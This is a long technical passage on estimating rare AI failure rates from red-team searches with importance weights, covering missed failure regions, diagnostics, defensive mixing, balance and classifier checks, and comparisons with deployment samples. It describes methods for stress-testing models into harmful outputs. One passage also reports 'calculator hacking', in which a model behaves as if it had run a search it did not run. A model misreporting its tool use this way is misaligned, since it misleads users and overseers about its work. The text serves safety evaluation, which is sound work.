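Suppose the system in case B also fails when x is below −3. Under the deployment distribution N(0,1), this region has the same probability as the region above 3, so the true failure rate doubles from 0.00135 to 0.0027. The search draws from N(3,1), where −3 is six standard deviations below the mean, so only about one draw in a billion falls below −3.

Only about one in a million searches of 1,000 draws therefore reaches the new region. In the rest, the ordinary estimate stays near 0.00135, half of the true rate, with a reported relative standard error of about 5.8%. The tester would report a 95% interval of roughly 0.0012 to 0.0015. When a search does reach the region, one draw there adds about 1,370 on average to the estimate, even though the rate cannot exceed 1. The ordinary estimate is unbiased only because these rare overestimates offset the usual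 underestimates on average.

The true standard error is about 750 times the failure rate. Reducing it to 10% of the failure rate would take about 56 billion draws from the search, compared with about 37,000 draws directly from deployment.

The failure-specific diagnostics do not detect the second region. In the population, the failure-specific effective sample size (ESS) of 1,000 draws falls from 228 to about 0.000002, but the value computed from a sample stays near 228. The failure-specific k̂ is still estimated from weights that never exceed 0.011. It extrapolates from the largest of these to slightly larger ones, and their shape gives no sign of a separate group of failures with weights above 700,000. A better formula would not help, because the search produces the same records whether or not the second region exists. The rule that a few draws are enough for this rare event was also based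 only on the failures above 3.

The general ESS and k̂ do give a warning in case B, but they give the same warning with or without the second region. Earlier, this warning was a false alarm for the ordinary estimate because we knew that all failures were above 3. A tester seldom knows where all the failures are, so a low general ESS should count as evidence that the search has barely sampled a large part of deployment. The tester then needs some other reason to believe that the system does not fail there.

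Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates this problem from a simple shortage of failures. Let h be the share of search draws that fail. For n draws, the squared relative standard error of the ordinary estimate is

(1/n) · [(1 − h)/h + χ²/h],

where χ² measures how much the mix of failures in the search differs from the mix in deployment. It is zero if the search makes every failing case more common by the same factor. In case B, h is 0.5, so the first term is 1. The second term is about 2.4 with only the upper failure region and about 560 million with both. Half of the search's draws are failures in either case, so a high success rate for the red team says little about coverage.

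### What the average weight reveals

Exact weights provide some evidence about unseen cases because their expected average is 1, and each region contributes its deployment probability to that average. If the sample misses a region, the sample's average weight tends to be below 1.

Checking the average weight would have helped in Chatterjee and Diaconis's search over a million points. The 1,000 draws missed the one point with half of the target's probability, but the ESS looked perfect because every weight was 1/2. The average was therefore also 1/2 instead of the expected 1, which shows that half of the target was missing.

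The signal is weaker in case B. In a search of 1,000 draws, the weights typically average about 0.7 with an estimated standard error of about 0.2, so a tester could not be sure that anything was missing. If the search drew from N(5,1) instead, the average would typically be about 0.06 with an estimated standard error of 0.03, and the tester would have little doubt that something was missing.

The search can miss failures even when the average weight is near 1. Case B's second failure region has only 0.00135 of deployment's probability, so missing it lowers the average by the same amount. Even in case A, where the average weight of 1,000 draws has a standard error of about 0.08, detecting a drop of 0.00135 at two standard errors would take about 16 million draws. The average weight can therefore show that the search missed a large part of deployment, but not that it missed a small region with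 many failures.

Many weight models remove even this signal. Kernel mean matching keeps the average weight on the search sample close to 1, and an unpenalised least-squares fit makes it exactly 1 if the model includes a constant term. In the example with a million points, a model whose weights must average 1 would change every weight from 1/2 to 1. The weights would then look perfect, although they describe only the half of the target that the search reached.

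Self-normalising has the same effect. In case B, dividing by the average weight of 0.7 gives a failure rate of about 0.0019, which is roughly the rate within the part of deployment that the search sampled. If the weights are known only up to a constant, there is no average to check.

Cross-fitting does not detect these failures, because the held-out cases come from the same search and miss the same regions. If a model's weights average 1 on the fitted cases, they will also average about 1 on the held-out cases.

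Weights estimated with a classifier can still show that the search missed a region if the tester does not rescale them. Suppose a log of 1,000 deployment cases includes about 500 at the point the search missed. The other 500 are spread over the same points as the 1,000 search cases, so a well-calibrated classifier gives each search case odds of 500 to 1,000 of coming from deployment. Each weight is then 1/2, and so is the average, as before. But overfitting can also lower the average. Testers should record the average before rescaling and treat a low value as a reason to investigate, not as a measure of how much the search missed.

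### Under-coverage in language models

Iterative unalignment, a method from Yang and colleagues, trains a copy of a language model to produce a chosen rare output more often. A training score rewards the copy for moving towards that output, and a penalty limits how far it moves from the original model. Yang and colleagues warn that the copy may learn a few ways of producing the output and neglect the rest. The neglected ways then appear less often in later training batches, which makes the problem harder to detect.

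Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a small constructed example in which the search concentrates on one side of the failure region. Most batches contained no samples from the other side, so the estimates of χ² were far below its true value. An ESS computed on the failures can likewise stay high while χ² is arbitrarily large. They therefore use ESS to adjust the strength of the penalty during training, but do not treat it as proof of coverage.

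Some of the alternative training methods failed in this way. A copy trained to imitate the highest-scoring outputs seen so far concentrated too strongly on them, and the resulting estimates were far too low. A penalty that was too weak led to the same result. Human red teams may run a similar risk if they spend most of their time on variants of prompts that have already worked.

Mean squared relative error, the usual measure of accuracy, can hide such underestimates. An estimate that is too low has a squared relative error of at most 1, while an estimate ten times too high has a squared relative error of 81. In one set of tests, Yang and colleagues' estimates were worst for a token with a probability of about one in ten billion, and they were consistently too low. Yet this token showed the largest improvement over direct sampling when measured by mean squared relative error. Yang and colleagues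 therefore measure error in orders of magnitude and count an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

One of their experiments resembles case B's second region. They trained a copy to produce the token "connect" and then used it to estimate the probability of broader events that counted either "connect" or another token. The error was lowest for "connect" alone and grew as they added tokens the training had not targeted. They describe these results as preliminary.

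In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a broader definition of failure more directly. They had a small model write stories and counted a story as a failure if its toxicity score exceeded a threshold. Two existing methods searched for stories that scored above 5. Liu and colleagues then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples.

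| Toxicity threshold | Reference failure rate | Error of twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Error of Angell and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 0.000044 | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| 4.5 | 0.000066 | 16% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.000122 | 37% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.000289 | 61% | 58% |

Every estimate Angell and colleagues made for a lowered threshold was too low. Their method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, steers the model towards failures by repeatedly keeping its most promising partial responses. It can still produce every response the original model can, so the underestimates probably come from regions that the search can reach but is very unlikely to sample.

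Liu and colleagues also prove that a search perfectly designed for the original definition would give zero probability to the added failures. If a tester changes the definition of failure after a search, the old samples may therefore not cover the new one.

The paper's own method was off by at most 14% at the lowest threshold. It samples only from the original model, but it generates more continuations from partial responses that look likely to fail and tracks the probability that each continuation represents. Its estimates are unbiased for any definition of failure.

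Sometimes the search finds no failures at all. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested Wu and Hilton's two search methods for finding prompts that trigger a rare token, using models with one, two and four layers and tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The methods are unbiased in principle, but for the rarest tokens they often found no triggering prompt and estimated the probability as zero.

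To handle estimates of zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that a tester would not have those probabilities in deployment. They propose an error measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero, which allows methods to be compared but does not improve the estimates.

A convergence check can also pass when the search has never reached the target event. Yang and colleagues gave the sampler of Dorman and colleagues, which makes repeated small changes to a response, 128,000 sequences for each of five target tokens. The sampler estimated the probabilities of the two most common tokens reasonably well but never produced the other three, whose probabilities were below two in a million. Yang and colleagues note that such chains can satisfy the Gelman–Rubin test, which compares parallel runs, without ever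 reaching the event. Runs that all miss the same region can still agree. Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and did not tune it for each token, so the comparison is stronger evidence about the convergence check than about how well the sampler could perform.

A tester has an obvious reason to doubt an estimate of zero, but much less reason to question Case B's estimate of 0.00135, which looks plausible and comes with hundreds of failures and a narrow interval.

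### Mixing deployment cases into the search

One protection against poor coverage is to take a fixed share λ of the search's draws from deployment itself. Hesterberg described this method, known as defensive mixing, in 1995. The new search distribution is (1 − λ)q + λp, which is at least λp everywhere. The true weights therefore become

p/((1 − λ)q + λp) ≤ 1/λ.

With λ = 0.1, no true weight can exceed 10. Unlike truncation, this limit adds no bias to the ordinary estimate, because mixing changes the draws themselves.

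The table shows the effect in case B with 1,000 draws. The last column gives the chance that at least one draw falls in the second failure region.

| Share from deployment (λ) | Largest possible weight | Relative standard error, upper region only | Relative standard error, both regions | Chance of reaching the second region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 5.8% | About 75,000% | 1 in a million |
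| 0.1 | 10 | 6.2% | 136% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.3% | 79% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8.8% | 61% | 49% |
| 1 (direct sampling) | 1 | 86% | 61% | 74% |

If all the failures are in the upper region, mixing makes the estimate somewhat less precise. Keeping the standard error at 5.8% takes about 14% more draws with λ = 0.1 and 2.3 times as many with λ = 0.5. If there are failures in both regions, mixing greatly reduces the real error, but 1,000 draws are still too few. With λ = 0.1, 87% of searches would still miss the second region and give an estimated failure rate near 0.00135 with a standard error of about 6%. With 100,000 draws, about 13 would fall in the second region, and the relative standard error would be about 14%.

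The deployment draws also bound the probability of a region the search missed. If none of n draws falls in a region, its probability in deployment is below about 3/(λn) with 95% confidence. For 1,000 draws and λ = 0.1, the bound is 0.03, the same as from 100 direct draws. Reducing the bound to a tenth of case B's true failure rate would take about 110,000 draws.

Mixing helps the self-normalised estimate even when there is no second region. With λ = 0.1, the estimate's relative standard error in the original case B falls from 285% to about 11%, because 100 of the 1,000 draws come from the bulk of the deployment distribution and stabilise the total weight.

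In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used defensive mixing to estimate how often language models fail on simple maths problems. They wrote nine problem templates with blanks for names and numbers, each with about 100,000 possible versions, and took the uniform distribution over these versions as the target. They counted a failure when a model's most common answer over several attempts was wrong. Over ten rounds, their search raised the probability of the values that appeared in failed problems. They then mixed in the uniform distribution with λ = 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.

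The search treats each blank separately, so reductions in probability multiply across blanks. Ten rounds can reduce a value's probability to about 35% of its original level. One template has six blanks, so the search could underrepresent some of its problems by a factor of more than 500. Mixing with λ = 0.1 limits that factor to 10.

The effect of mixing varied between models and templates. The largest saving in model runs was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template where about 81% of its failures shared one value. With λ = 0.1, the search needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally narrow interval. With λ = 0.3 it needed about 85 times fewer, and with λ = 0.5 about 83 times fewer. On another template, more mixing increased the same model's saving from 5.3 to 8.6 times. Kim and colleagues conclude that λ needs little tuning.

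These savings apply only to settings in which the intervals proved reliable. Kim and colleagues calculated a reference failure rate for each template from a billion resampled draws, and counted a setting only if about 99 of 100 repeated intervals contained that rate. A tester without such a reference could not tell which settings to exclude. Kim and colleagues' weights were also exact, because they had specified the target and the search themselves.

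In a red-team exercise, testers can mix in randomly chosen prompts from the deployment log without knowing q. The limit of 1/λ holds for any q, so any larger estimated weight must be wrong. With λ = 0.5, the true weight for the mixed search is 2w/(w + 1), where w is the weight for the original search. The same relative ratio gave an estimate ten times too high in case B, when the tester applied it to draws from the search alone. It is correct here because half of the draws come from deployment.

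For the same reason, defensive mixing has to be planned before a search starts. Applying the mixed search's weights to draws from a finished search would limit the size of the weights, but it would not add any cases from the regions the search missed. To add those cases, the tester would have to run the system on new deployment prompts, with the same model version, settings and judge as in the original search.

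## Checking the reweighted sample against deployment data

After a search has finished, testers can also use a deployment log to examine whether the estimated weights reproduce deployment, which ESS and k̂ cannot show. They do this by comparing the reweighted search with real deployment cases. Some comparisons need only the logged prompts, while others require running the system on them.

### Balance checks

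A balance check compares the weighted average of a feature, such as prompt length, in the search sample with its plain average in the deployment log. The tester divides the difference by its standard error, which includes the noise from both samples.

In case B with the flattened weights (the true weights raised to the power 1/3), the reweighted mean of x is 2, while the deployment mean is 0. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the standard error of the difference is about 0.08, so the gap is about 25 standard errors. The same weights passed the ESS and tail-shape tests even though they gave an estimate 118 times too high.

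A weight model that balances a feature during fitting will pass the check on that feature automatically. Balancing procedures make the averages match by construction. A least-squares fit does the same if ŵ is a weighted sum of features φⱼ(x), because setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

average of ŵφⱼ over the search = average of φⱼ over the log.

This equation holds no matter how far ŵ is from the true weights. Fresh log cases do not help detect bad weights either, because the average of φⱼ will be nearly the same in them. The tester therefore has to hold out features as well as cases.

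The analyst in case A who balanced only on whether a prompt is hostile would pass a check on that feature even though the failure rate is wrong. A check on whether a prompt is borderline, which was not used in the balancing, would reveal the error, because borderline prompts make up 74% of the reweighted search and 9% of deployment.

Two samples can also have the same average but different tails. Suppose a weight model in case B produced a pseudo-target with the correct mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1. The check on the mean would pass, but the estimated failure rate would be 4.6 times the true rate. Comparing the shares of cases above several thresholds would reveal the difference.

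Rare features need a strict tolerance. If a tester accepts any difference below 0.1 standard deviations, the hostile share in case A could be 2% instead of 1%, which raises the failure rate by about 70%. Comparing the difference with its standard error is safer. With the tripled hostile weight, 1,000 search draws and 10,000 logged prompts, the hostile share is 2.9% in the reweighted sample and 1.0% in the logs, a gap of more than six standard errors. A tester who checks a hundred features should expect about five to differ by at least two standard errors by chance.

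The most relevant feature to check is the predicted chance of failure, m(x), from an outcome model fitted to other data. The correction of Shi, Liu and Zhou subtracts the imbalance in m from the ordinary estimate. In the earlier example of that correction, m averages 0.0063 in the reweighted search and 0.0027 in the log, and subtracting this difference removes most of the error.

Balance checks can also expose regions that the search missed. If the system in case B also fails below −3, a log of 10,000 cases will contain about 13 from that region, while the search will almost certainly have sampled none. The tester can see this without running the system, but only if they think to check that region. A log of 1,000 cases has about a one-in-four chance of containing no cases from it.

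The check can fail even when the weight model is correct. With the true weights in case B, the reweighted mean of 1,000 draws is typically around 0.5, because the search has almost no draws below 0. The check correctly shows that the sample represents deployment poorly, but the ordinary estimate of failures above 3 is still accurate. Noise in the reweighted mean can also hide a real error. The model with a slope of −2.7 instead of −3 typically gives a reweighted mean of around 0.7, too close to 0.5 to distinguish, but its estimate of failures above 3 is 2.6 times too high.

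### Training a classifier on the reweighted sample

To look for differences that nobody thought to check, the tester can train a classifier to distinguish the reweighted sample from deployment cases that were not used to fit the weight model, then measure its performance on held-out cases. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the classifier gives a random case from one sample a higher score than a random case from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means that the classifier separates the two samples no better than chance.

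*Contrastive Neural Ratio Estimation for Simulation-based Inference* (Miller, Weniger and Forré, 2022) used this test on ratios learned by neural networks. In simulation-based inference, scientists infer the parameters of a simulator, such as the mass of a planet, from the data it produces. The ratio is how much more likely some data are under one parameter value than on average over all values. If the estimated ratio is correct, a classifier should be unable to distinguish data simulated with that one value from data simulated across all values and reweighted by the ratio.

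Miller and colleagues compared two ways of learning the ratio. NRE-B trains a network to pick which of several parameter values produced the data. Its loss does not change if the ratio is multiplied by any function of the data, so the learned ratio can contain an arbitrary factor of that form. The factor cancels when parameter values are compared for the same data, so inferences about the parameters with NRE-B were accurate. However, the reweighted data were wrong, and the classifier could distinguish them from the data they were meant to match. NRE-C adds the option that none of the parameter values produced the data, which removes the factor from the ideal solution. The classifier could not distinguish data reweighted with NRE-C from the data they were meant to match.

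Miller and colleagues also show that normalising the weights does not fix NRE-B, because normalisation cancels only factors that are the same for every case, and NRE-B's factor varies. In a failure search, a classifier test on normalised weights therefore checks the pseudo-target but not the scale. The test would not detect a forgotten sample-size factor, which affects only the ordinary estimate, but the average weight before normalisation would reveal it.

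Skipping normalisation can make accuracy misleading. If one sample has ten times the total weight of the other, a classifier can get high weighted accuracy by always guessing the heavier sample. The AUC avoids this problem because it depends on how the classifier ranks cases from the two samples, not on the samples' total weights.

The AUC is a poor guide to the error in a rare failure rate. The table gives the highest AUC that any classifier could achieve for several weight errors from earlier examples.

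| Weights | Self-normalised estimate | True rate | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case B, flattened | 0.159 | 0.00135 | 0.92 |
| Case A, balanced only on hostility | 0.0094 | 0.0029 | 0.83 |
| Case A, routine weights split into 17 and 1 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.72 |
| Case A, hostile weight tripled | 0.0068 | 0.0029 | 0.51 |
| Case A, hostile weight zero | 0.0009 | 0.0029 | 0.505 |

These are large-sample values. The classifier test catches the two largest errors, but it also rejects the split weights, whose estimate is correct. It would almost certainly miss the last two errors, because with 1,000 search draws and 10,000 logged prompts, the AUC of a typical classifier has a standard error of nearly 0.03, which is too large to distinguish 0.51 from 0.5. The balance check on hostile prompts finds the tripled weight easily because it tests for that difference directly.

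Classifier accuracy close to chance would bound the bias, but a tight bound requires very large samples. If no classifier can distinguish the equally weighted samples with accuracy above a, the failure rate is off by at most 2a − 1. Limiting the bias to a tenth of case A's failure rate would require showing that a is below 0.50015. Even reducing the standard error of the accuracy to the gap between 0.5 and that threshold would take about 12 million cases.

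An AUC of 0.5 may also mean that the classifier is too weak. Miller and colleagues suggest testing its power by checking whether it can distinguish the two samples before reweighting. This test is too easy in a failure search because the original samples differ so much. In case B, the AUC before reweighting is 0.98. A harder test is to introduce a known error, such as tripling the weights of one type of prompt, and check whether the classifier detects it. The classifier should also use different features from the weight model. In case A, a second classifier whose only feature is whether a prompt is hostile would have an AUC of exactly 0.5 with the weights balanced for that feature.

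### Betting against the weights as cases arrive

Deployment cases usually arrive over time, and a tester may want to stop as soon as the weights are clearly wrong. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every batch would eventually produce a false alarm. Sequential tests avoid this by measuring evidence as the money a gambler would win by betting against the hypothesis that the weights are correct.

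Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, developed a test of this kind for estimated weights. Each case has a score, such as the error of a model's prediction. When a new deployment case arrives, the method computes a weighted p-value, the share of the total weight on cases with higher scores, with ties broken at random. If the weights are right, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gambler then multiplies her wealth by

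1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where she chooses ε before seeing p. A positive ε is a bet on large p-values and a negative one a bet on small ones. If the hypothesis is true, her chance of ever multiplying her initial wealth by c is at most 1/c. An alarm at a hundredfold gain therefore has at most a 1% chance of being false, however long the test runs.

In case B, the tester can use x as the score. With the flattened weights, most deployment cases have lower x than most of the reweighted search sample, so the p-values cluster near 1. A gambler who always sets ε to 1 would multiply their stake a hundredfold after about 13 deployment cases.

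The tripled hostile weight in case A is much harder to detect. If the score is 1 for hostile prompts and 0 for others, the p-values average 0.51 instead of 0.5, and a hundredfold gain would take about 8,000 cases even with the best constant ε. As with balance checks, it helps to test for a specific difference. A bet designed to distinguish a hostile share of 1% from one of 2.9% would take about 520 cases.

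Prinster and colleagues tested their method on medical expenditure data, with a harmless change in the mix of patients after the 500th of 3,000 cases. A standard unweighted test raised an unnecessary alarm, while the weighted test adapted and did not. On images with added brightness, the weighted test tolerated mild corruption and raised an alarm when the corruption was severe. When they changed the relationship between inputs and outcomes in the medical data, the weighted test needed about 116 cases on average to detect the change, compared with 537 for a method that tracked prediction errors directly.

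Their system keeps updating ŵ as new cases arrive, so it raises an alarm only when it can no longer adapt. A tester checking a particular set of weights has to freeze them first. Otherwise the updates may correct an error that remains in the reported failure rate.

Something other than the weights can also cause an alarm. Prinster and colleagues test a hypothesis that also assumes the same input leads to the same distribution of outcomes as before. In a failure search, a new model version or a stricter judge would violate this assumption. The researchers run a second test on the inputs alone to help separate the two explanations. A tester interested only in ŵ can use a score that depends on the prompt but not the outcome, though the test will then miss any error in ŵ that does not affect that score.

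The guarantee is weaker for an adaptive red team. Prinster and colleagues originally claimed that the p-values were always independent when the weights were right. A later revision gives a counterexample with three observations and adds the condition that each case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. A red team that builds each prompt on the last answer violates this condition. Reusing one fixed set of search cases for every p-value is also a problem. Any sampling error in that set affects all the p-values, so over a long enough run the gambler could profit from the error even if the weights were exact.

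### Running the system on deployment cases

The most direct check is to run the system on a random sample of deployment prompts and compare its failure rate with the reweighted estimate. The comparison can reveal errors from weights, scale and coverage.

If N independent draws contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N. The limit rises to about 4.7/N with one failure and about 6.3/N with two. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) apply the same calculation to 100,000 conversations. A failure with a rate of 3 in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing in them at least once.

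Large overestimates can be detected with few deployment prompts. In case B, the flattened weights give an estimated failure rate of 0.159, and 18 prompts without a failure are enough to reject that estimate at the 5% level. Smaller errors require more prompts. With the tripled weight in case A, the tester expects 6.9 failures per 1,000 prompts, while the system produces 2.9 on average. Even if the estimate were correct, there would be a 9% chance of seeing three or fewer failures in 1,000 prompts. With 3,000 prompts, the expected counts are 21 and 9, which are much easier to tell apart.

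Underestimates take more work to detect, because the tester has to observe more failures than the estimate predicts. If case B has its second failure region, the search's estimate predicts about 13 or 14 failures in 10,000 deployment draws, but the system produces 27 on average. For a failure rate of one in a million, even the 3/N limit requires three million draws. Testers can still check the same weights on a more common type of failure, but passing that check does not guarantee that the weights are accurate for the rare type.

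Direct samples also have errors. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations from earlier ChatGPT deployments and had a new model write the next response. They sampled uniformly, so there were no weights to estimate. Across 60 combinations of failure category and model release, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate later observed. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

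To find the cause of the large errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses to conversations from its own deployment. Most of the large errors remained, so the cause was mainly differences between the test environment and the real one. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A tester should therefore confirm that the reference reproduces known deployment rates before attributing a disagreement to the weights.

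Realism tests have the same limit as the classifier test. In a separate experiment on coding tasks, Williams and colleagues used one language model to simulate the results of tool calls and another to tell real transcripts from simulated ones. When the simulator had better information, the share of simulated transcripts that the second model mistook for the real ones rose from 11.6% to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. This is strong evidence that the transcripts looked realistic, but it can't rule out a large relative difference in the rate of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts.

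Testers outside a company seldom have its deployment log. Sheahan and Carroll instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and compared the resulting failure rates with those in OpenAI's private data. The error was less than about elevenfold for 95% of the predictions. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six failure categories most closely tied to tool use and long tasks than for the others. Testers can therefore use an old public log to detect a gross error in ŵ for ordinary chat, but it is a poor reference for agents.

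A large private log also makes it possible to avoid estimated weights. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) estimate what share of views on Pinterest goes to content that breaks the rules. An existing model gives every item a risk score, and they sample items with probabilities that increase with the score and the number of views. The weights are known because the researchers choose these probabilities. Violations were 6 to 11 times as common in their samples as in samples drawn by views alone.

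A tester in case A could do the same with a log of 60,000 prompts, which contains about 600 hostile ones. That is enough to assemble a test set with the red team's mix of prompt types. Running the system on 1,000 prompts from this set would be as precise as running it on about 10,000 random ones. The test set cannot include attacks that no user has sent, but those do not contribute to the failure rate under the logged distribution.

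When Dobi and colleagues change their risk model, they compute the estimate with both the old and new scores and check that the results agree within sampling error. Red teams allow a similar comparison, because two teams with different methods should arrive at the same deployment failure rate after weighting. If they disagree by more than sampling noise, at least one estimate is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, since both teams may have missed the same region.

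### A direct comparison with exact weights

Angell and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of weighted and direct estimates. They used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without added jailbreaks, and five language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For each request and model, they drew 10,000 responses directly and 1,000 from an altered copy of the model. A separate model judged whether each response was harmful.

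The direct samples showed that testing each request once can miss many that lead to harmful responses. For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful response when the model always chose its most likely next token, but 74% led to at least one after 10,000 random responses. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to decide how strongly to alter each model, how much of the original to mix back in, and when to switch back to the original during a response. They then used each model's settings for all of its requests. Most of the weighted estimates were close to the direct ones, and they got close with fewer draws than direct sampling needed. In smaller tests on sycophancy and hallucination, with 20 prompts each, the weighted estimates were at least as accurate as direct ones at every sample size.

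The comparison left out every request with a direct estimate of zero, which was about 73% of requests for Phi-4 and about 82% for Olmo-3-7B. These requests could still have provided a partial check. If 10,000 direct draws contain no failures, the rate is probably below 0.0003, so a weighted estimate of 0.01 would be clearly wrong. Counting the weighted estimates above 0.0003 would have tested for overestimates among the rarest failures.

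Leaving out the zeros also distorts the remaining comparison. A request with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a failure in 10,000 draws. The comparison includes the request only if it does, and its direct estimate is then at least 1 in 10,000. That is at least ten times the true rate, so a correct weighted estimate will appear far too low.

Even without this selection, the direct estimates are least reliable for the rarest failures. Their relative standard error is about 10% for a failure rate of 1 in 100, 32% for 1 in 1,000 and 100% for 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the 95% interval for a direct estimate of 0.001, which is 0.00048 to 0.0018 (the paper misprints the upper end as 0.00018). One of their weighted estimates for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible direct sample could confirm.

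Angell and colleagues also ran a check on reworded requests. Grok-3 wrote 25 versions of each request, and they estimated each version's harm rate from weighted samples. They then drew 200 new responses directly for the version with the highest estimate. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates favours those that are too high by chance, so fresh draws were a good test. The direct rates broadly agreed with the weighted ones, although this comparison again excluded zeros.

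All these results used exact weights. They support importance sampling of responses to a fixed prompt, down to rates of roughly 1 in 1,000, but provide no evidence about weights that a classifier or density model estimates from two samples of prompts.

### Testing the weight model on a known search

A tester can evaluate a weight model by creating a search whose density is known but hidden from the model. The tester draws samples from a known p and a known q, fits the weight model to the samples alone, and compares ŵ with the true ratio. The tester can also define some cases as failures and compare the estimated failure rate with the true one. Repeating the test many times separates systematic errors from sampling noise and shows whether ESS, k̂ or a balance check gives a warning when the estimate is wrong.

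Rizvi, Pettee and Nachman (2023) ran tests of this kind for physics in *Learning Likelihood Ratios with Neural Network Classifiers*. In the simplest test, the two distributions were normal with variance 1 and means of 0.1 and −0.1. They trained each type of classifier 100 times on a million samples. With standard classification losses, the average absolute error in the ratio was about 0.008. Two other losses gave errors of 0.015 and 0.025, but training the network to learn the log of the ratio reduced both to about 0.008.

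The errors were largest where there were few data. In the range from −3 to 3, all four losses gave similar results near the centre. Further out, the ratios from the two less common losses quickly diverged from the truth, while those from the standard losses stayed within 3% of it. For simulated particle collisions, where no formula for the densities exists, Rizvi and colleagues approximated the true ratio with normalizing flows, which are neural networks that can both generate samples and compute their probability density.

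Case B is much harder than their normal example. Their true ratio is e^(0.2x), which stays between about 0.5 and 1.8 for x from −3 to 3. In case B, the weights range from 0.011 at the failure threshold to 90 at the centre of deployment. An average error of 0.008 would be excellent for a typical weight, but it is almost as large as the weight of a failure at the threshold. Testers should therefore measure relative error on failing cases.

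A tester can use language models to run a hidden-density test on text. If one model generates prompts to represent the deployment distribution and another generates prompts to represent the search, their token probabilities give the exact weight of every prompt. The samples from Angell and colleagues would also suit this test. The tester could hide the token probabilities, fit a classifier to responses from the original and altered models, and check whether its weights reproduce the known harm rates. The study did not run this test.

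The tester can also use real prompts, selecting each from a deployment log with a known probability and treating the selected prompts as the search's output. The weight model receives only the text of the selected prompts and of the log. The true weights are inversely proportional to the selection probabilities. This method preserves the variety of real prompts, but it cannot reproduce attacks missing from the log.

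A weight model that passes on a synthetic search may still fail on the real one. Logistic regression on x succeeds when the synthetic search is N(3,1), but if the real search were narrower than deployment, the log weight would be curved and the same model would be wrong. The synthetic search should therefore be at least as far from deployment as the real search appears to be, and its failures should be as rare and its prompts as repetitive. The test should also include regions that the search almost never reaches, to show whether any of the checks detect them.
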